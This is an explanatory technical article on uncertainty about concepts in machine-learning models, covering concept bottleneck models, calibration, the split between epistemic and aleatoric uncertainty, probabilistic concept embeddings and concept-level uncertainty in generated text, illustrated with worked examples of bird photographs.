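# Uncertainty about concepts in machine-learning models: what it means, how it is defined and what it is used for

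## Concepts, class labels and two kinds of uncertainty

In machine learning, a concept is a human-understandable attribute of an input that a model predicts or represents, such as "has a long tail" for a photograph of a bird, "bone spur" for a knee x-ray, or "praises the service" for a restaurant review. Some models predict concepts first and then use them to predict the final label, so that a person can check which concepts the label is based on. Concept uncertainty is uncertainty about one of these attributes, while class uncertainty is uncertainty about the final label, such as the bird's species. People easily confuse the two, partly because both are usually shown to the user as a number between 0 and 1. But a model's output can have low uncertainty about the species and high uncertainty about the tail, or the reverse. Researchers also disagree about what it means for a model's output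 to be uncertain about a concept.

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from bird photographs, medical images and short texts. These are fairly easy cases, because someone can list the concepts in advance and find labels for them.

### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the main design in this field its name and its standard form, though models that predict attributes on the way to a label go back at least to 2009. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g takes the input x and returns a value for each concept. The class predictor f takes those values, and nothing else, and returns the class:

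ŷ = f(g(x))

Research on CBMs has grown since 2020. *What's in the Bottle?* by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identified a bird's species, out of 200, from 112 yes-or-no attributes. This task used the 11,788 photographs of the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which many later studies also use. They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the formulas below, L is a loss (a penalty for the gap between a prediction and the truth), c stands for the true concepts, y for the true class, and i runs over the training examples.

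1. Independent training fits g to the labelled concepts by minimising Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ), cᵢ), and separately fits f to the true concepts by minimising Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
2. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the outputs of g by minimising Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising Σᵢ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)], where λ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the class.

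As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept. It approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

This choice matters for uncertainty. An independently trained f is fitted only to concept values of zero and one, so a value of 0.5 is unlike anything in its training data. A sequentially trained f is fitted to such intermediate values and the classes that tend to go with them. Under joint training, g can also shift its values to suit f, so a 0.6 for "long tail" may reflect the species as much as the tail; researchers call this leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes a similar trade-off: joint training often classifies best but lets concepts drift from their intended meanings, while independent training keeps them closest to those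 meanings but suffers from the mismatch between training and use. In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, the species error rate was 19.9% for the joint model, 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On the x-rays, the training method made little difference.

Models also differ in what g hands to f. A soft CBM hands over the concept probabilities themselves. A hard CBM hands over only yes or no for each concept, and there is more than one way to get from a probability to a yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, average the class prediction over the possible combinations of concepts, each weighted by its probability:

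p(y | x) = E[p(y | c)], with c drawn from p(c | x)

In practice, this means sampling yes-or-no values many times. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a simpler rule, which rounds each probability to 0 or 1. Suppose a class requires two concepts, and g gives each a probability of 0.6. Rounding marks both concepts as present, so the model predicts the class with certainty. Averaging, if the concepts are independent, gives the class a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the model decides against it. A soft CBM passes the pair (0.6, 0.6) to f, and the result depends on how f treats values between 0 and 1. Rounding therefore discards the concept uncertainty, averaging carries it through to the class, and a soft CBM can do something in between.

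The other reason for building a CBM is that a person can intervene by replacing a predicted concept value with their own, after which the model recomputes the class. An intervention changes a number inside the model, so it doesn't test whether changing a real bird's tail would change its species. Koh and colleagues simulated the person with the dataset's concept labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its f was trained on true concepts. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when they corrected it, because its concept values no longer matched the concepts.

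In the sequential and joint models for the bird task, f takes the raw scores that are converted into concept probabilities. These scores have no true value to substitute, so Koh and colleagues set each one they intervened on to the 5th or 95th percentile of its range in training. When they trained a joint model whose f took probabilities, interventions worked better, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues also assume that the person intervening always knows the correct value. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, object that people are often unsure, and they let the person supply a probability instead of a 0 or a 1.

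### Concept uncertainty without class uncertainty, and the reverse

Comparing uncertainty about a concept with uncertainty about a class takes a common scale. The usual one is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose a class applies whenever concept c₁ or concept c₂ is present. If c₁ has probability 1 and c₂ has probability 0.5, the class has probability 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 0.5) = 1. The class is therefore certain even though there is one bit of uncertainty about c₂. A person who checks c₂ will improve the model's description of the input but will not change its decision.

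Havasi and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an animal classifier that has only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both. Given a clear picture, the classifier can assign probability 1 to both concepts and still assign 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog. Intervention can't help because the concepts are already correct. The example violates what they call the Markovian assumption, that the concepts c carry all the information about the class y that the input x holds. This is written I(y; x | c) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

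A standard inequality covers both cases. For a given input, and for a hard CBM that averages over concepts,

H(class) ≤ H(concepts) + H(class | concepts)

In the "or" example, the right-hand side is 1 + 0 bits and the class entropy is 0, while in the cat-and-dog example, the right-hand side is 0 + 1 bits and the class entropy is 1. Concept uncertainty is therefore an upper bound on class uncertainty only when the concepts determine the class, and even then it gives little indication of how far below that bound the class uncertainty is.

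The cat-and-dog problem arises more often in some datasets than in others. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that it cannot arise with the full set of CUB labels, because each species has its own combination of values for the 112 concepts. To study the problem, the paper randomly removes three quarters of the concept groups, leaving 22 concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) creates a more severe version from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Its 256 classes are the combinations of eight yes-or-no attributes, but the model gets labels for only six of them, so each combination of the six fits four classes. If those four were equally common, knowing all six labelled concepts would still leave two bits of uncertainty about the class.

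A model's confidence in a label is not evidence that it is confident about the underlying concepts. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary class predictor, such as logistic regression, will output a label even when the concepts it uses are severely uncertain. A user who looks only at the label will not see this uncertainty.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and calibration

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, but doesn't identify the cause. Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input or its labels and remains however good the model is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word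 "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could look up the answer only to the second.

A single probability cannot register the difference. If a coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If nothing at all is known about the coin's bias, averaging over every possible bias also gives 1/2. What differs is how far the candidate models spread around that average, and this suggests a way of measuring the two parts. Write w for the weights of a network, and average over the weights that the training data leave plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman present the resulting split for class predictions, and for a concept c it reads

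H[p(c | x)] = E H[p(c | w, x)] + I(c; w)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which stands for the aleatoric part. The second is the information that the true answer would give about the weights, which stands for the epistemic part. If two equally plausible networks both give "long tail" a probability of 0.5, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average probability is 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic.

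The division is less firm than the formula suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that it depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap when a model uses one feature may separate cleanly when it also uses a second, so adding a feature can remove uncertainty that no amount of data on the first could. Researchers also dispute whether existing estimates can tell the two kinds apart. In *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), the baseline methods produce epistemic and aleatoric scores that correlate above 0.7.

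Calibration is a separate matter again: it is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the condition for class labels, and its counterpart for a concept with predicted probability p̂ is

P(c = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

When a calibrated predictor gives photographs a 70% chance of showing a long-tailed bird, 70% of them do. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration worsened in the networks of its day even as classification error fell. It favoured temperature scaling, which rescales all of a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. The common measure of calibration, also named in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), is expected calibration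 error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and take the weighted average of the gaps.

Calibration describes a collection of predictions and doesn't guarantee anything about any single one. If 30% of the birds in a collection have long tails, a predictor that outputs 0.3 for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help identify which birds have long tails. A predictor that is well calibrated on birds like those in its training data may also be poorly calibrated on other birds.

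### Three photographs and five answers

Suppose a concept predictor gives "has a long tail" a probability of 0.5 for each of three photographs. In photograph A, leaves hide the tail. In photograph B, the view is clear, but the species is unlike anything in the training data. In photograph C, the tail is clearly visible and of medium length, and people disagree about whether to call it long.

The entropy is one bit for all three photographs, but the sensible response to each is different. For A, a second picture from another angle would settle the question. Asking a person to look at the first picture would not help, because people cannot see through the leaves either. For B, almost anyone could answer at a glance, and training the model on similar birds would fix the problem for future photographs. For C, neither another angle nor more training on similar birds would help much. Asking more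 people would show how opinions are split. A stricter definition of "long" would end the disagreement, but it would also change the question being asked.

By the usual definitions, B is epistemic uncertainty and C is aleatoric. A is aleatoric if that one photograph is the only evidence, though even then a better model might recognise the species from its beak and infer the tail. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart in text. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the review sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might assign a 60% probability to positive sentiment about the service because its training data contained few such hedges, or because the sentence really is half-hearted and competent readers would disagree about it.

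The standard bird labels capture these distinctions poorly. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a single annotator labelled each image in the original dataset and gave each concept a certainty score from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). These scores can reflect the uncertainty caused by the leaves in photograph A, but not the disagreement over photograph C, because that would require a second annotator. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues then replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is. A bird whose tail is hidden therefore gets the tail label of its species, and a model trained on such labels learns to give definite answers about parts that the image doesn't show.

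Researchers have attached the phrase "concept uncertainty" to at least five different things, and the resulting measures need not agree. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compared scores on randomly drawn test images, some computed from a concept's probability and others from the spread of its internal representation. The spread-based score was often low even for concepts that were visibly unclear, whereas the probability-based score from the paper's own method tended to be higher. The scores came from differently trained models and the images were only a handful of illustrations, so this is weak evidence about which measure is better, but it does show them diverging on the same picture. The five answers are these:

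1. Concept uncertainty is a matter of the probability that the concept is present, so that a value of 0.5 is as uncertain as a concept can be, whatever the reason.
2. It is spread in the model's representation of the concept, as in the Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Model of Kim and colleagues (2023), which, as *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes it, represents each concept by a probabilistic embedding (a distribution over positions in the network's internal space, where an ordinary embedding is a single point).
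3. It is doubt about the probability itself, which Mukherjee and colleagues express as an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, whose width grows as the model's several concept predictors disagree.
4. It is human doubt, whether one person's hesitation over a bird whose tail is out of sight, which Collins and colleagues record as a probability, or the spread of answers among several people.
5. It is doubt about what the unit means, the sense in which *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats misalignment between a unit and its intended concept as a form of uncertainty, so that a "long tail" unit that in fact responds to forest backgrounds would be doubtful even at 0.99.

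## Uncertainty as the probability that the concept is present

The simplest measure of a concept's uncertainty uses only the probability p that the concept predictor already gives that concept. The score can be the variance of a yes-or-no variable, p(1 − p), or the entropy H(p) from the previous section. Entropy is computed here with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat (one bit is 0.693 nats).

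At p = 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the entropy is 0.325 nats; at p = 0.99, they are 0.0099 and 0.056 nats. Both scores peak at 0.5 and fall symmetrically on either side, so they always rank individual concepts in the same order of uncertainty. Their sums over many concepts can give different rankings, because entropy gives relatively more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1. If all 112 bird concepts have a probability of 0.99, their total variance is about the same as that of four concepts at 0.5, and their total entropy is about the same as that of nine.

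For the three photographs, where p is 0.5 each time, the calculation is short:

| Photograph | p(1 − p) | H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| A: leaves hide the tail | 0.25 | 0.693 nats |
| B: unfamiliar species | 0.25 | 0.693 nats |
| C: people disagree about "long" | 0.25 | 0.693 nats |

Both scores are functions of p alone, so no refinement of the formula could separate the rows.

This view still has several advantages. The score requires no extra computation, whereas measures based on disagreement need several trained models. A hard CBM can also use these same probabilities directly in its class prediction, by averaging over concept values. Anyone with labelled examples can check whether the probabilities are right, which is harder to do for a width or a spread.

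### Whether concept probabilities are calibrated

That check matters because p(1 − p) measures something real only if p is calibrated. Suppose that among all the photographs given probability p, a fraction q really show the concept. The average squared error of the prediction is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If the model's probability p equals the true fraction q, the second term is zero and the error is p(1 − p). If the model gives 0.9 where the true fraction is 0.6, the variance score is 0.09 but the actual error is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, more than three times as large.

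Published measurements of concept calibration conflict. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including their own, which learns how concepts vary together so that correcting one also updates related ones. The expected calibration error of the concept predictions ranged from 1.9% to 3.3% on the bird photographs of CUB and from 2.2% to 7.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals. The CIFAR-10 concept labels, however, came from an image-and-text model. On synthetic data with built-in dependencies between the concepts, the error ranged from 13.5% to 23.6%, and the models predicted only about 62% of the concepts correctly.

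*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse figures for the standard design. On a scale from 0 to 1, its fully supervised CBM had a calibration error of 0.32 on both CUB and celebrity faces, 0.38 on computer-drawn shapes and 0.41 on skin lesions. The paper's main metric doesn't sort predictions into groups, but a version that does also gave 0.32 on CUB, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the more than tenfold gap on that dataset.

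On the drawn shapes, the CBM identified the concepts almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, yet its calibration error was still 0.38. Since nearly every answer was right, the probabilities must have been on average about 0.38 away from the correct 0 or 1 (assuming the usual cut-off of 0.5). The predictions were therefore underconfident, and p(1 − p) would mark many correctly identified concepts as highly uncertain. The baseline weights its training loss to compensate for rare concepts, which pushes their probabilities up and may explain part of the gap on CUB. This weighting should matter much less on the drawn shapes, where the concepts separate cleanly, so the cause of the underconfidence there remains unclear.

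Debole and colleagues' method does much better, with errors of 0.02 to 0.04 on all four datasets. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts a new case from similar labelled cases) to the internal representation of a pretrained vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Labels equivalent to 340 fully labelled images were enough. A simple linear classifier on the same kind of representation did about as well on the drawn shapes, but had an error of 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on the faces, so much of the calibration seems to come from the Gaussian process.

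Even the low calibration errors that Vandenhirtz and colleagues report on CUB don't show that the probabilities are accurate in the middle of the range, where concept uncertainty is supposed to be informative. About 95% of the concept predictions were correct, so most of the probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1. Expected calibration error weights each group of predictions by its size, so if 5% of predictions had probabilities near 0.5 and were off by 0.3, they would add only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the total. A model can therefore have a calibration error of 2% and still be badly wrong in the middle of the range.

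Calibration also depends on the labels it is measured against. Most CUB models learn from labels that Koh and colleagues made uniform within each species, so a calibrated probability for photograph A matches how often birds of that kind have the label "long tail", whether or not the tail is visible. Photograph C raises a related difficulty. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns class labels, argues that high confidence is not meaningfully calibrated when annotators split evenly, even if the prediction matches the majority. A concept predictor trained on majority votes can fail in the same way and still pass the standard test.

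### Repairing the probabilities

Some miscalibration is easy to fix afterwards. Temperature scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(z/T), where z is the model's raw score and σ is the sigmoid function that turns it into a probability. A value of T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Platt scaling, which *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes as tailored to yes-or-no outcomes, uses σ(az + b) and fits both a and b. The offset b can undo a shift that has raised every probability for a rare concept, which temperature scaling cannot do because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

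Wrong labels are a harder problem, since a correction fitted to them inherits their errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* points out that random cropping, a routine step in training, creates some wrong labels, because a crop can remove the tail from an image labelled "long tail". Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each label moves the model by an amount proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives to that label. The paper's alternative loss multiplies this amount by 1 − π again, so a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 has half its usual effect.

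This makes the model less sensitive to stray labels, but the formula also implies that the predicted probability can differ from the frequency of the labels. Suppose, as an idealised case, that 90% of a group of indistinguishable images carry the label "present". Cross-entropy settles at p = 0.9. Under the alternative loss the pulls balance at p = 0.75, because 0.9 × 0.25² equals 0.1 × 0.75². The variance score would also rise from 0.09 to about 0.19, even though the images and their labels were the same.

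### Concept labels without human annotators

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the concepts. Labels are expensive, and many recent CBMs take their concepts from a language model instead, which leaves no human labels to calibrate against. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to control the uncertainty of the language model's labels with a "distribution-free" guarantee, which assumes no particular shape for the data's distribution. Their procedure has six steps.

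1. For each class, they ask GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for the most important features for recognising it. This gives a list of candidate concepts.
2. For each image, they give the candidates for its known class to Grounding-DINO, a program that locates objects from a description in words. It returns boxes, each with a concept and a confidence t between 0 and 1.
3. They keep the concepts with t ≥ 1 − λ. A larger λ keeps more of them.
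4. They score the kept set with three losses, described below, and give an empty set the worst score, 1.
5. On n images set aside for calibration, they find for each loss the smallest λ at which the average loss is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is a target chosen in advance. They then use the largest of the three values of λ for every image.
6. They label kept concepts as present and all others as absent, and train a CBM on these labels. For concepts with too few examples, they paste image patches that show the concept into other training pictures.

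The first loss, discriminability, is one minus the image's total similarity to the kept concepts divided by its total similarity to the concepts of all other classes. The second, coverage, is the average distance in meaning from each candidate for the class to the nearest kept concept. The third, diversity, is one minus the sum of distances between pairs of kept concepts divided by the sum of distances between pairs of all the candidates.

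The theorem states that the expected value of each loss on a new image is at most its α. It assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the whole collection. This is true when all the images are drawn at random from one pool, but photographs from a new region or a different camera would break the assumption. The fifth step subtracts (1 − α)/n to correct for the finite sample. This correction is small, less than 0.001 with 1,200 calibration images and α = 0.2.

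The result also holds only if the targets are attainable. If no λ meets a target, the procedure sets λ to 1 and keeps every concept the detector found. If the expected loss still exceeds α at λ = 1, no choice of λ can satisfy the bound.

The theorem bounds an average property of sets of concepts. It doesn't bound the chance that a given label is false, because adding a concept to the kept set can never raise any of the three losses, whether or not the concept is in the picture. Li and Huai show a bird for which the method drops the incorrect candidate "yellow eyes", and they credit the discriminability criterion. But by their formula, keeping "yellow eyes" would have lowered the discriminability loss too. The method dropped it because the detector's confidence was low, so whether the labels are true still depends on how good the detector's scores are.

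In the experiments, the targets were 0.7 for discriminability and 0.2 for each of the other two. Li and Huai report that their method met all three on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and CUB. On CIFAR-10 its discriminability loss was 0.68, compared with 0.99 for VLG-CBM and 0.88 for LaBo, two earlier methods that also take concepts from a language model. They measured this on the calibration images, which they had also used to set the threshold, so it is weak evidence about new images. The CUB result is also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. The formula compares one species' concepts with those of 199 others, so if the lists are of similar length, the loss should be close to 1, well above 0.7. Perhaps the experiments used a normalised version.

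The gains in classification were modest. On CUB, the full method reached 75.5% accuracy, against 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. On each model's worst species, accuracy was 25.0%, 20.0% and 16.7%. Li and Huai's method also got 20.0% there without the pasted patches, so the improvement over VLG-CBM came from the extra training images those patches provide. Li and Huai also counted how often a test image was classified correctly with a concept set that met all three targets. With ten concepts in use on CUB, their method did this for 75% of images, against 67% for VLG-CBM and 69% for LaBo, but the measure favours a method tuned to the same three targets. None of the measures compares the kept concepts with CUB's human labels, although that comparison would be the best test of whether the method reduces false labels.

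### Concepts in generated text

Generated text has no fixed list of concepts at all. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, treat a concept as a unit of content, such as "Apple's establishment in 1976", and estimate its uncertainty from how far repeated answers to the same question support it. They sample five answers from GPT-3.5, ask the model to list the concepts in each, and pool the lists, merging concepts that are nearly equivalent. A separate classifier then estimates the probability s that a given answer entails a given concept. The uncertainty of concept j over N answers is

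U(cⱼ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log sᵢⱼ

In their example, the question is who founded Apple. The names of the three co-founders appear in every answer and score 0.004. The founding year scores 0.175, and the sale of Ronald Wayne's stake, which appears in only one of the four printed answers, scores 7.965.

U resembles entropy, but it keeps rising as support falls, whereas entropy is highest when support is evenly split and returns to zero when the answers consistently leave the concept out. When Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 stories with a happy tone, "sad tone" scored 7.216, although the model avoided sadness about as consistently as it could. The logarithm also makes U very sensitive to a single omission. If four answers support a concept at 0.99 and the fifth at 0.001, U is about 1.39, compared with 0.01 if all five support it at 0.99. U therefore measures lack of support, and an answer can fail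 to support a claim just because it is short. For example, the claim that Wayne sold his stake is true, but it scores high because the answers rarely mention it. That score is little evidence of whether the model would get the claim wrong if asked.

Wang and colleagues tested whether U identifies hallucinated concepts on three question-answering datasets. They measured the chance that a hallucinated concept scores higher than a supported one, where 0.5 is guessing. CLUE scored 0.87 to 0.88, and a baseline that used only the entailment classifier scored 0.66 to 0.76. However, the same type of classifier also produced the labels, marking a concept as hallucinated when the dataset's reference answer did not entail it. The test therefore measures agreement with the reference answer more than truth, because a true detail that the reference omitted would count as a hallucination.

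They also asked crowd workers to choose the more relevant of two concepts and the more relevant of two sentences for 100 questions. Concept-level uncertainty predicted the less relevant concept 91% of the time, while a sentence-level method predicted the less relevant sentence 58% of the time. This supports the narrower claim that scores for single pieces of content are easier to interpret than one score for a sentence that mixes several. However, the workers judged relevance to the question, not accuracy.

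### When one number is enough

A probability near 0.5 does not show why the model is uncertain, so it does not help in choosing among the different remedies that the three photographs need. Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge requires information beyond p. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from the same binary entropy, but trains several concept detectors and measures how far they disagree to divide it into these two parts.

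Many decisions don't require the reason, however. Suppose a doctor must decide now, from one x-ray, whether to proceed as if a bone spur is present. Let M be the cost of missing a real one and F the cost of a false alarm. Proceeding has the lower expected cost whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2, so a probability of 0.5 is a clear reason to proceed even though the concept is as uncertain as it can be. Whether the 0.5 comes from a blurred image or too little training data doesn't matter, because the expected loss of each of the two options is the same in both cases. The source does matter when there is a third option, such as ordering another scan, whose value depends on what the new scan would reveal.

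A reviewer who has time to check only the most uncertain half of the predictions doesn't need calibrated probabilities, only the order of the predictions by uncertainty. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, found that fitting a single temperature cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change this order, and so didn't change which predictions would be reviewed. The same holds for concepts if they all share one temperature. If each concept has its own temperature, the order across concepts can change, so a policy that corrects the most uncertain concept first may pick a different one.

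The bone-spur argument depends on the probability being calibrated for the case at hand, which is most doubtful for photograph B because its species is unfamiliar. For a familiar kind of bird, a probability of 0.5 can mean that half of such birds have long tails. There is no such group to count for B, so the threshold rule would use a probability that nobody has been able to check.

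## Uncertainty as spread in the model's representation of a concept

The three photographs of tails all got the same uncertainty score because the score used only the probability of 0.5. A model can provide more information if it represents each concept as a region of its internal space instead of a single value, because the size of the region gives a second number alongside the probability. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design, called ProbCBM. The paper's motivating case resembles photograph A: the picture doesn't show the tail, but the training label, copied from the species, still marks it as long.

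### How ProbCBM measures spread

For each concept, ProbCBM turns the input x into a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over points z in a 16-dimensional space:

p(z | x) = N(μ, diag(v₁, …, v₁₆))

Here μ is the centre of the distribution and vⱼ is its variance in dimension j. The network outputs both. Each concept also has two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The probability at a point z depends on which anchor is nearer:

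p(c = 1 | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and a is a learned positive number. The concept's probability is the average of this expression over 50 points drawn from the distribution.

Suppose the space had one dimension, with anchors at 1 and −1 and a = 5. A very narrow distribution centred at 0.5 gives the concept a probability of 0.99. With a variance of 1, the probability drops to about 0.69, because many of the sampled points are nearer the "absent" anchor at −1. A distribution centred at 0 gives 0.5 whatever its width, so two photographs with the same probability can have different spreads.

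Later papers describe the uncertainty score in different ways. Kim and colleagues say that they use the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a diagonal matrix is the product of the variances. What they say they calculate is the geometric mean of the variances, the 16th root of that product:

U = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₆)^(1/16)

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* uses the product of the variances rather than their geometric mean. Both scores always rank concepts in the same order, but they can differ greatly in size. If 15 of 16 variances equal 1 and the other falls from 1 to 0.01, the geometric mean falls from 1 to 0.75, while the product falls from 1 to 0.01.

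The labels don't tell the network how wide a distribution should be. Kim and colleagues train the concept predictor with cross-entropy on the averaged probability, plus a small penalty for differing from a standard Gaussian:

½ Σⱼ (vⱼ + μⱼ² − 1 − ln vⱼ)

This penalty pulls every variance towards 1. On a clear photograph, cross-entropy favours a smaller variance, because a wide distribution keeps the probability from getting close to 0 or 1. Where the labels are unpredictable, narrowing the distribution does little to reduce the cross-entropy, so the variances can stay large.

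That mechanism should produce a wide distribution when leaves hide the tail, if the labels of such photographs vary. But it should also produce one when people disagree about a tail of medium length, so nothing in the training makes the scores for photographs A and C differ. Photograph B shows an unfamiliar species, and the network has no training examples that would make its distribution wide. Kim and colleagues describe probabilistic embeddings as mainly a way to represent uncertainty in the data rather than in the model.

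### Tests on birds and other animals

Kim and colleagues tested ProbCBM on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. They used only the 45 AwA2 attributes that a picture can show, which excluded attributes such as "fast". Adding the spread didn't reduce accuracy. On CUB, ProbCBM and an ordinary CBM both predicted 95.6% of the concepts correctly, and ProbCBM identified the species in 71.8% of images, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary CBM. On AwA2, both models predicted 97.5% of the concepts correctly, and class accuracy was 88.0% for ProbCBM and 87.7% for the ordinary CBM. A version with the same anchors but no spread was almost as accurate on both datasets, so the argument for including the spread depends on the uncertainty scores.

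The main test of those scores measured how many images became more uncertain when a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels covered their centre. It compared ProbCBM's score with the entropy of the predictions from three other models: an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, and a CBM that used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results. ProbCBM's score rose on the largest share of CUB images. Larger patches and stronger hue changes raised the score further.

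The test has two weaknesses. First, the CUB images were 299 pixels wide, so the square covered less than 5% of the area and would have left many of the 112 concepts in view. Uncertainty should rise for a concept under the square but not for one elsewhere in the picture. Second, the test compares different models. ProbCBM outputs probabilities as well as spreads, so comparing the spread with p(1 − p) inside the same trained ProbCBM would have shown more directly whether the spread adds anything. In one of Kim and colleagues' illustrations, for the concept "buff legs", two birds with hidden legs have wide distributions that lie between the two anchors, so their probabilities are probably close to 0.5 and p(1 − p) would be high for them too.

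Some other examples suggest that the score reflects a missing cue or a conflict with the training labels, even when the picture is clear. In an experiment with images made of handwritten digits, 0 and 1 never appeared together, so a 0 was good evidence that there was no 1. When an image contained neither digit, the uncertainty about "contains a 1" was high, even though the image clearly had no 1. Similarly, ProbCBM gave high uncertainty to "horns" and "spots" for a deer that had neither, because the labels assign both to every deer. A user might still want to know about such conflicts, but they are different from ambiguity in the picture.

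When Kim and colleagues sorted ProbCBM's test predictions into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy. They report this only for ProbCBM's own score, so the result doesn't show whether the spread predicts errors better than the probability does. An intervention replaces a concept's distribution with the correct anchor, which sets that concept's spread to zero. The model uses the remaining spread to compute an uncertainty score for the class.

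### A conflicting result from 2025

The paper on preference optimisation reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The low spreads on its example images, mentioned earlier, depend partly on how the paper scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Scaling p(1 − p) is simple because its maximum is always 0.25. The product of 16 variances has no fixed maximum, so whether a score counts as low depends on a choice that the paper doesn't explain. For one bird, the concept listed as the most uncertain under ProbCBM scores 0.56, while two others listed for it score 0.64 and 0.61. The paper may have scaled each concept separately, in which case scores for different concepts can't be compared.

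The higher p(1 − p) scores came from a CBM trained with the paper's own loss, which can pull probabilities towards 0.5 even when the labels are fairly consistent, as the previous section showed. A high score on an unclear image is therefore partly due to the model being less confident in general. For a photograph of a bird with white underparts, this CBM's score for the concept was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the image was cropped closer and rose to 1.00 when a block hid the bird. An ordinary CBM scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.04 on the same three images, while ProbCBM's score rose from 0.68 to 0.76 with the closer crop.

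The quantitative test has a simple design:

1. Take every CUB training image and cover a randomly placed block, using three block sizes.
2. For each model, calculate how the uncertainty of the "correct concepts" changes.
3. Plot the distribution of these changes and measure the area above zero, which is the share of cases in which uncertainty rose.

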